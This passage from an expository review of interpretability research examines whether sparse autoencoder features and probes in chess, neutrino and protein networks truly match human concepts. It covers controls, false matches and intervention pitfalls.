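| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on the two prediction tests. The trained SAE's margins over the baselines are uncomfortably small on those tests, but no single baseline matched it on every test. Across the layers, models and SAE types with repeated runs, training gave a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-feature test and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

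The baseline that kept its directions near their random starting points also had a good deal of room to learn. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in that 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature starting close enough to reach a given concept is about $10^{-316}$, but by "reach" they mean a cosine of 0.8. The baseline's success at causal editing is therefore weak evidence against the trained SAE. The two fully frozen versions are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse at it.

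Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' good prediction scores partly to the number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will line up with a concept by luck. They give two replies to the possible defence that SAE features carry meaning in groups rather than individually. Researchers label and steer features one at a time, and the best baseline came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE even with five features.

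### Luck among millions of comparisons

Suppose that an SAE has 10,000 features and researchers compare each of them with the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. That makes 4.33 million pairs. If an unrelated feature and concept pass the match threshold only once in 100,000 tries, the expected number of false matches is still

$$10{,}000 \times 433 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \approx 43.$$

Forty-three would be about 4% of 1,000 reported matches, but most of 60. Researchers can estimate the false-match rate by shuffling the labels and counting the matches that remain. One physics study used this idea in a permutation test for enstrophy, a measure of the swirling in a flow.

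The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Keeping the chance of even one false match below 5% would require a false-match rate of $0.05 / 4{,}330{,}000$, or about one in 87 million, and many real but imperfect matches would fail too. Retesting the matches on a second sample keeps more of the real ones. If the 43 chance matches have to pass the same threshold again on new data, the expected number of survivors is $43/100{,}000$, practically zero. Even a much looser second threshold, one that unrelated pairs pass 1% of the time, would leave only 0.4 on average. This works if the samples are independent, because a coincidence in one then has no tendency to recur in the other. If positions from the same chess game, or closely related proteins, appear in both samples, some chance matches are more likely to recur.

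A feature that only counts pieces near the king can match king safety because the two go together in chess generally. Testing on more samples won't rule out such a match, because the two will go together in those samples too.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs, which aims to keep the share of false discoveries below a chosen level. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature's strengths. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals, but no connection of their own with the concept. A feature counts as a match only if it predicts the concept better than copies typically do. Since the copies preserve correlations, this can also screen out a feature that matches only because it is correlated with another feature in the set. Tens of thousands of features are too many to estimate all the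 correlations, so the procedure first keeps only those with the highest average strength. This step could easily remove a detector for a rare concept.

### A correlated property takes the concept's place

Researchers can control for a correlated property by comparing inputs that differ in the concept but share that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with an updated form of control task. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that position still predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else does. Probes are scored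 by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another.

The most thorough example involving features that nobody trained to match anything comes from particle physics. IceCube is a detector made of light sensors frozen deep into the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino interacts there, it can produce charged particles that give off light, which the sensors record as pulses. PolarBERT is a transformer that estimates from these pulses the direction the neutrino came from. Some pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, meaning that no neighbouring sensor on the same string detected light at about the same time. Auxiliary pulses are more likely to be noise.

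In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the 256 activations that PolarBERT uses to summarise an event. They split a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, confirming them, and intervening. The best candidate responded to bright events with almost no auxiliary pulses. On the confirmation set, it separated these from dim events with mostly auxiliary pulses with an AUROC of 0.91.

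Clean events in this sample tend to be brighter, so the feature might have tracked brightness alone. To test this, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched clean and auxiliary events on the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of the light), the number of non-auxiliary pulses and the neutrino's direction. In the strictest comparison the AUROC fell to 0.79, still well above chance, so brightness explained only part of the result. Among clean events only, the feature separated bright from dim with an AUROC of 0.82, so they call it a "bright-clean" feature.

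People often name features by looking at their strongest examples, but doing so here would have missed much of this. Among the top 1% of activations for the bright-clean feature, clean events were about 15 times as common as in the whole sample. The same was true of another candidate, but on the discovery set its lowest AUROC after matching was 0.51, compared with 0.82 for the bright-clean feature. The researchers rejected this candidate, which may have been slightly too strict. It was on for only 1.4% of events, and a feature that is on so rarely can hardly achieve a high AUROC even if it is always right.

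Matching also has limits. For a feature that responded to auxiliary activity, the team could not match events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because mostly auxiliary events hardly ever had as many as clean events. Researchers can separate the two properties by changing the input instead. When the team injected artificial auxiliary pulses into events, the auxiliary feature grew stronger and the bright-clean feature grew weaker, as expected from their names.

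They also trained four SAEs from different random starting points. A bright-clean feature appeared in all four and passed every matched control in three. An auxiliary feature appeared in three but passed every control only in the first, so conclusions based on that feature alone are much less secure. In each SAE, however, more than 100 features increased with the auxiliary share of an event, and more than 100 decreased with it. This suggests that the broad pattern comes from PolarBERT, even where the individual features depend on the SAE.

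PolarBERT did not rediscover cleanliness or brightness in the strict sense, because its input includes each pulse's charge and auxiliary flag, and its first training task included predicting the total charge.

### The information is there, but the output doesn't depend on it

PolarBERT's summary of an event feeds a small final network, the direction head, which estimates the direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested whether this head used the features they had validated. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°. Setting the bright-clean feature to zero (ablation) changed the error by 0.03°, while ablating unrelated features that were on equally often changed it by 0.02°. Steering, by writing the values typical of clean events into auxiliary events, had no more effect than the controls. Since the head might have relied on many weak features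 at once, the team also removed all 194 features that declined as the auxiliary share rose. This had an effect in only one of the four SAEs.

The direction head responded to a different direction in activation space, which accounted for 98% of its sensitivity over the whole test set. That direction didn't closely match any validated feature or labelled quantity. It describes the head's sensitivity averaged over events, but for the typical event it explained none of that sensitivity.

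The researchers then froze PolarBERT and trained a second head on the same activations to predict the error in the direction estimate. This uncertainty head did depend on the bright-clean feature. Removing the feature multiplied the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. Whether a network uses a piece of information can therefore depend on which output we examine. The new head shows that the information was usable, but not that the original network used it.

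The median direction error was 51.3° over all events, 20.2° for the 20% with the most charge, and 3.2° for the 20% that the uncertainty head rated best. Selecting events with an ordinary linear probe for high error gave 3.4°, so building such a selector did not require an SAE. The SAE helped to show that the information was going unused and which parts of it had physical names. The uncertainty head's ratings also reflected more than a few obvious properties of the input. A classifier given only the pulse count, the total charge, two measures of auxiliary activity and the neutrino's zenith angle separated high-error from low-error events with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the uncertainty head.

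The unused information was left over from earlier training. Before PolarBERT learned to estimate directions, a probe could recover total charge from its activations with an $r^2$ of 0.997. Afterwards the $r^2$ was 0.960, because training on directions had made the network begin to lose information about total charge, which the direction head didn't need.

### When the intervention misleads

Another feature in PolarBERT seemed to matter a great deal. Its average strength rose with an event's total charge, and ablating it increased the direction error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Despite this pattern, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues concluded that the feature supports a well-formed summary and that the head doesn't use it as a brightness signal. For single events, the feature barely distinguished high from low charge (AUROC 0.53). Strengthening it also increased the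 error, which was lowest at the feature's normal value. Any change to the feature gives the head activations unlike those it had learned to handle. The same kind of feature explains the exception among the four SAEs, where the group of clean-event features happened to include one and removing the group changed the output by about 10°.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. In cases they call pernicious, the unusual activations switch on pathways that are normally inactive, so the resulting behaviour reveals little about how the network ordinarily works. They propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. Simpler precautions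 are to try several intervention strengths, as the neutrino team did, and to copy in values from real inputs instead of zeros, though a real value can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of an event.

Interventions can also miss a real effect, because networks often have a second pathway that compensates for the one removed, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Removing larger groups of features guards against this but raises the risk of including a support feature.

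*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a matched feature passes an intervention test, and checks the test as well. The experiment used SAEs on two small Pythia models, at two layers each, and selected features that were strongly associated with a particular next word. The researchers then removed each feature and measured how much worse the model's predictions became where that word came next ($\Delta L_C$) and everywhere else ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). A feature passed if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and

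$$\frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96.$$

Of 405 features, 45% passed the test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but associated with other words. A strong association is therefore evidence that a feature affects the matching prediction, but the test detected no effect for more than half of the features.

Some of those failures may be due to the test rather than the features. To check, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies the test to directions calculated to influence the word in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the SAE features passed, so insensitivity can't explain most of the failures. In the larger model, removing the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, and the test could not be validated at either layer. In a different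 test, which turned features on where they were normally inactive, 65% of the features passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

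## Which human chess concepts have been found in chess networks?

McGrath and colleagues looked for 209 concepts in AlphaZero, including 93 from Stockfish and 116 of their own. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, is a co-author.

The concepts vary a lot in complexity. Stockfish's king safety score combines the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around a king, the pawns sheltering it, and several penalties. The custom concepts are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork) or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. There are fewer than 209 distinct concepts, because the 93 Stockfish scores come from only 13 underlying concepts, each calculated for different sides and phases of the game.

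### Probing AlphaZero throughout its training

For each graded concept, the team fitted a sparse linear probe to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. They repeated this for every layer of AlphaZero, using copies of the network saved at many points during its million training steps. This gave each concept a match score for every combination of layer and training step tested. The fitting procedure was always the same, so any difference between a concept's scores must come from AlphaZero's activations. The earliest copies also serve as a rough random-network control, because they had learned almost nothing.

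There were two other controls. One was a probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations, and many concepts scored higher on the activations. The other was a probe trained to predict a random number assigned to each position. This second control is weaker than it sounds, because even a very flexible probe can't predict random numbers for positions it wasn't trained on. It mainly guards against mistakes such as test positions leaking into the training data.

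The most complex concept on the list is Stockfish's total score, which combines all the others. The probes could barely predict it before 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, and $r^2$ levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. AlphaZero's play changed quickly in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, its network went from rating all first moves about equally to preferring the standard openings.

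One custom concept, the mate threat, is present when the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Match scores for mate threats rose throughout the network. Detecting a mate threat requires working out the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. The probes also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the enemy queen.

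Part of the gradual rise from layer to layer comes from the network's construction. Each of its basic operations combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it needs several layers to follow a bishop's move across the whole board. The team saw this happen with a method that uses no labels, non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a small number of learned patterns. In the first layer, one pattern marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. In the third, another counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. (Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not already have.)

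Probing a second training run with a different random start produced much the same grids. AlphaZero's preferred moves varied more between runs. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a pawn move. This shows that finding the same concepts in two networks is a poor guide to which of two good moves each will choose. It doesn't suggest that some runs had learned less, because the two moves are about equally good in opening theory.

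### Concepts that scored badly, faded or came out differently

Low scores were most common among the pawn concepts. One of these counts a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop, where they get in its way. A few concepts scored close to zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty lowered the scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs more weights to track them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

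The probes also predicted Stockfish's overall threats score fairly poorly, which is surprising given how well they predicted specific threats. The score is a weighted sum of many threats, and AlphaZero may weight them differently. Alternatively, the network may spread the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

Linear probes detected several concepts best in an early layer and less well in later ones. In a well-trained network, this happened with threats and with imbalance, a score that compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. Later layers may use the information and then discard it, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, researchers who look only at the last layer would miss these concepts.

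The most interesting mismatches came from the total score. The team took the probe for layer 10 of the fully trained network and looked at the roughly 15 test positions (0.05%) with the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the team examined, so they didn't select it from many results.

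The errors arise because the two programs search differently. Stockfish extends its search until a sequence of captures is over, so its evaluation function never needs to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's network does have to account for this, because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. McGrath and colleagues describe the errors as a "difference of opinion" between the two programs.

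This reading is convincing for those 12 positions. The team fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's score, but the probe's largest errors were in the direction of a better judgement of the position. AlphaZero has probably learned something closely related to Stockfish's score rather than the score itself, namely who will be ahead once the obvious captures are over. This doesn't explain all the errors, and the team expects that many of the others are simply failures of the probe.

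### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation?

To see how these concepts relate to who AlphaZero's network expects to win, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation $v$, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from a list of concept values $c$:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b).$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weights $w$ measure how strongly each concept is associated with a better evaluation, and the team fitted them separately at each stage of training.

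The first analysis used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had approached the standard values in chess books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The second analysis used six Stockfish scores, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. Space, which counts safe squares in the centre, came later and had a low weight. Imbalance contributed almost nothing.

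Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying games before he saw any of these results. The team gave him 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment is a different kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on probes or Stockfish's formulas.

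AlphaZero's evaluation of who is winning seems to track factors that human players consider, and it seems to have learned them in roughly the order that beginners do. But the regression only compares concepts calculated from the board with the final evaluation, and doesn't examine the computation in between. The network could compute its evaluation in some other way that happens to agree with a weighted sum of human concepts in most positions.

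McGrath and colleagues write that their probes can measure only correlation, "and not causation in any forms", and explain why causation is hard to test. If a queen is pinned, it stands between its own king and an enemy piece. A researcher might test the effect of being able to capture the queen by moving it out of danger, but that would put the king in check and alter many other concepts too. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

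### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did intervene on activations. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Like McGrath and colleagues, they examined the network without the search; with only a single pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes the words of a text, so each activation belongs to a particular square. It also receives the position directly, unlike Othello-GPT, which must infer the board from a list of moves.

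They wanted to know whether the network calculates future moves or relies entirely on patterns in the current position. To find positions that require calculation, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network could not, which left about 22,500. Below, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

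The main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations for that square carried information that Leela needed.

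The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55.

They also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information between squares according to its own weights. In one head in layer 12, a single weight controls the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, but setting this one to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

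Other heads matched a simpler human concept, how the pieces move. The researchers inspected all 360 heads and identified 22 that followed knight moves, 27 that followed bishop moves and 29 that followed rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. Blocking the matching heads reduced the log-odds of Leela's top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

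A probe on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe was slightly more complex than a linear one because it scored pairs of squares, but the low accuracy on the random copy shows that its success depended mostly on what Leela had learned.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the interventions and the probe support the same account. However, the filtering favoured sacrifices in which the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. This happened in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study therefore shows that Leela looks ahead in some sharp positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. It also followed only one line of play per puzzle.

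Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several possible continuations. How it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

### Correct calculations that the network does not play

A concept can affect a network's output without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network with the logit lens, a technique that feeds a middle layer's activations straight to the output stage to show which move the network would output at that point. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

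Look-ahead worked almost normally in these positions. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles Leela solved. In 97% of cases, the network also rated the player's winning chances higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

To find out what overruled the calculation, Sandmann and colleagues turned to the Stockfish 8 scores that McGrath and colleagues had used, but they applied them to moves instead of activations. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and that move leads from position $s$ to position $s_m$, the layer's preference for a concept $c$ is

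$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

This is how much the concept would change on average if one picked moves according to that layer. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Leela's final choices fit this pattern. 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead.

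They then shifted the activations at layer 13 in the direction that reduces the preference for dealing with the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solution rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random directions achieved. The network newly solved 519 of these puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before.

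It is less clear that the change worked by removing a late override, because with the same setting the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. More likely, the change made the network choose attacking moves more often in general, which helps in puzzles because most of them are built around a forced win. The experiment does show that a preference described in human terms affects Leela's choices, and that finding a working calculation inside a network is not enough to predict its move.

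### Checking features against written chess rules

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, began with learned features and then tested what they meant, whereas the studies above began with a concept or a type of calculation and searched for it. They used a stronger Leela network, BT4, and two methods related to the SAE. The first, a transcoder, predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input, using only a few features at a time. The second does the same for attention and also shows which square a feature's strength came from. Each method learned 16,384 features per layer.

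Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, and the network's individual units averaged 2.05. For a stricter test, Lin and colleagues wrote an exact rule for what each of 21 features seemed to detect, and measured precision and recall square by square. The table shows some of the results, with F1 calculated from their precision and recall figures.

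| What the feature seems to mark | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
| A queen that can be exchanged | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
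| The starting square of the network's preferred move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

The perfect score is the least informative, because the input already encodes where the opposing knights are. The tactical concepts, which require some calculation, match less well. When the mate-threat feature is active, it is wrong about one time in three, and it misses nine out of ten mate threats.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall mostly to feature splitting, in which the network's features divide a concept more finely than the written rule does. That is plausible for the starting square, because every move has one and a feature might mark it only for certain kinds of move. For mate threats, the explanation would be more convincing if other features covered the missing 90%. Some of the lost precision comes from strict scoring, which counts a feature as on once it exceeds 10% of its maximum strength.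 The 21 examples were also chosen from nearly half a million features, so they don't show how common such matches are.

To test whether a feature matters, the team steered it by adding $\alpha$ times its contribution to the activations, then measured how much the probability of a move changed. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature.

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture. Such failures are rare, as BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

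The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook cannot recapture there. The network had features for both facts. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its strength from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. Three attention features carried information from the bishop's square to h7. Cutting that link lowered the probability only to 23.4%. Steering the three features with $\alpha = -2$ lowered it to 0.7%, but this may exaggerate their importance because it reverses their normal values instead of just removing them.

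A white pawn on g2, next to White's king, contributed to the mistake, although the pawn has no role in the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The similar results are good evidence that the network uses this feature to register the pawn.

The reason the pawn matters is less certain. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the network overvalue defense. They point to a queen-exchange feature that weakened by 37% when they removed the pawn feature. But steering the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by less than 4 percentage points, a small part of the 62-point increase. The overvaluing of defense they describe resembles the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela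 network, though Lin and colleagues' example is a single position.

### How many features match a human concept?

A chosen set of examples can't answer this, but a roughly random sample of features in *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), comes closer. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers of Maia-3, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make. They described the first 20 features of each layer, and the order of the features is arbitrary.

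In the first of the two layers, 18 of the 20 features had a description and two were not interpretable. In the second, Monroe and colleagues captioned 18 features, but four were not interpretable and one was only partly so. Across both layers, 31 of the 38 features (82%) had a description, counting the partly interpretable one as having none. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about two thirds and 90%.

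Many of the descriptions are standard chess ideas. One feature marks squares from which a knight can give check, another an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and a third an enemy king in danger of back-rank checkmate. Other descriptions are more specific than textbook concepts, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner. A few features respond to either of two unrelated patterns, such as queenside castling or a certain arrangement of pawns, and calling these interpretable is generous.

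The 82% is probably closer to an upper estimate than a typical figure. The descriptions come from the positions that activated each feature most strongly, and the researchers did not report precision or recall for them. The researchers also picked these two layers partly because early tests suggested these were the easiest to interpret. Maia-3 learned from human games, so human concepts are less surprising there than in AlphaZero.

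Maia-3 also shows that a concept need not have a fixed place in a network. Its input includes the rating of the player it should imitate, which researchers can change without altering any weights. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much this affected moves in which a knight forks the king and queen. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 of a layer, out of eight layers. The average depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders, but by less.

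## Which biological concepts have been found in protein and genome models?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, built from twenty common types. To train a protein language model, researchers hide some amino acids in a sequence and have the network predict them from the rest. ESM-2, the network that Simon and Zou searched, was trained on about 50 million sequences. Its successor, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion, according to Biohub (2026), the research organisation that released it.

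A protein chain folds into a compact shape in which amino acids from distant parts of the chain touch. During evolution, a change at one position often comes with a compensating change at the position it touches, so information about these contacts can help a network predict hidden amino acids. An early finding about protein language models was that their attention weights, which control how much information passes from one position to another, reveal many of these contacts.

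Researchers still use this test. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a talk on the ESMC preprint of the same title, Yoo describes a probe that predicts contacts from ESMC's attention weights. It was fitted to 20 examples and tested on 20,775. The probe could hardly have learned to predict contacts from so few examples alone. But contacts leave traces in protein sequences, so finding them in a network doesn't show that it has learned the physics of folding.

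### Thousands of matches in a small network

Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, with about 8 million parameters. For each of its six layers, they trained 20 SAEs and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts on part of their first protein sample. In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features matched at least one of the 433 concepts, with an F1 above 0.5 on both protein samples. The matches covered up to 143 different concepts.

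Many of these concepts are domains, which are stretches of a protein that form a structural or functional unit. One example is the kinase domain, found in enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Others are smaller, such as disulfide bonds, zinc fingers, and the short sequences that direct a protein to the mitochondria.

For comparison, they ran the same test on the 320 individual activations, or neurons, in each layer. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and these covered 15 concepts. The SAE had 2,548 matching features, but it also has 32 times as many features as a layer has neurons. The matches made up 25% of features and 14% of neurons.

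The gap between 143 concepts and 15 is better evidence, though a larger set is also more likely to include a good detector for any given concept. The scoring may also have undercounted the neurons' matches, because Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's activation to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neuron as on above a threshold. This misses any neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative activation. The comparison still supports their conclusion that ESM-2 rarely has a single neuron dedicated to a concept.

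The shuffled-weight control is more convincing. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each set of ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs on the result, and repeated the analysis. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. Like a random language model, the shuffled network preserved information about which symbol it received. The analysis found no evidence that it also represented how several amino acids are arranged, which is what defines a concept like a zinc finger.

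The control therefore shows that the trained network's zinc-finger features are evidence of learning but its glycine features are not, even though the best glycine feature has an F1 of 0.995. Simon and Zou tried only 6 settings per layer for the control, instead of 20, but that difference is far too small to explain a drop from thousands of matches to none.

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Some of the others went unmatched because the database is incomplete. One feature activates at a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it lacked the Nudix label, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so the scoring had counted a correct detection as an error.

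Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used features to find at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures. Missing labels make features look less precise than they are. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because a feature's activity alone can't prove that a label is missing. Each case needs independent evidence, as InterPro provided for the Nudix box.

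### Is it fair to count recall by domain?

All these match counts depend on calculating precision per amino acid but recall per domain. This rule raised the tyrosine recombinase feature's recall from 0.011 to 1.0.

An obvious worry is that almost any feature will be on somewhere in a long domain. A feature that is on at a random 1% of positions would hit a domain of 300 amino acids with a probability of

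$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

A random feature's precision, however, would only equal the share of all amino acids that lie in the concept's domains. Even with perfect recall, F1 reaches 0.5 only if precision is at least one third, so a random feature could pass only for a concept that covers about a third of the amino acids in the sample. Consistent with this, the shuffled network produced no biological matches under the same rule.

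The rule doesn't produce baseless matches, but it doesn't distinguish a feature that marks a whole domain from one that marks two positions in it. Both would count as "tyrosine recombinase" features, although the second may respond only to a small pattern that recombinases share.

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, scored their features both ways. They studied Boltz-2, a co-folding model, which predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Boltz-2 has a list of activations $s_i$ for each position $i$, and another list $z_{ij}$ for each pair of positions. A complex with 500 positions has 250,000 pairs, too many to give each one its own features. PairSAE therefore compresses the pair activations into a short summary for each position. It computes one set of feature strengths $h_i$ from this summary and $s_i$, and uses these strengths to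 reconstruct both kinds of activation. For pairs, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b.$$

This is a sum of one part that depends on $i$ and another that depends on $j$. It suits concepts that belong to a single position, such as being in an active site, but it can only roughly approximate a concept that belongs to the pair, such as whether $i$ and $j$ touch.

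The table shows the percentage of concepts for which at least one feature reached an F1 of 0.5 or higher. The looser rule counts recall by complex, so a feature only has to activate somewhere in each complex that has the concept.

| | Recall by position | Recall by complex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, middle layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
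| PairSAE, later layer of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

The looser rule multiplied the neurons' share by about 25 but only doubled PairSAE's, so it helps weak detectors most. Counting recall by domain therefore probably narrowed the gap between neurons and SAE features in Simon and Zou's study rather than creating it.

The table is less useful for judging PairSAE, because its features come from Boltz-2 and the neurons come from ESM-2. Boltz-2 was also trained on experimentally determined structures, while ESM-2 was trained only on sequences. This makes some matches less surprising. For example, one feature matches disulfide bonds with an F1 of 0.79 by position, but a structure already shows which sulfur atoms are bonded. Neurons from Boltz-2 and a shuffled copy of it would be better comparisons.

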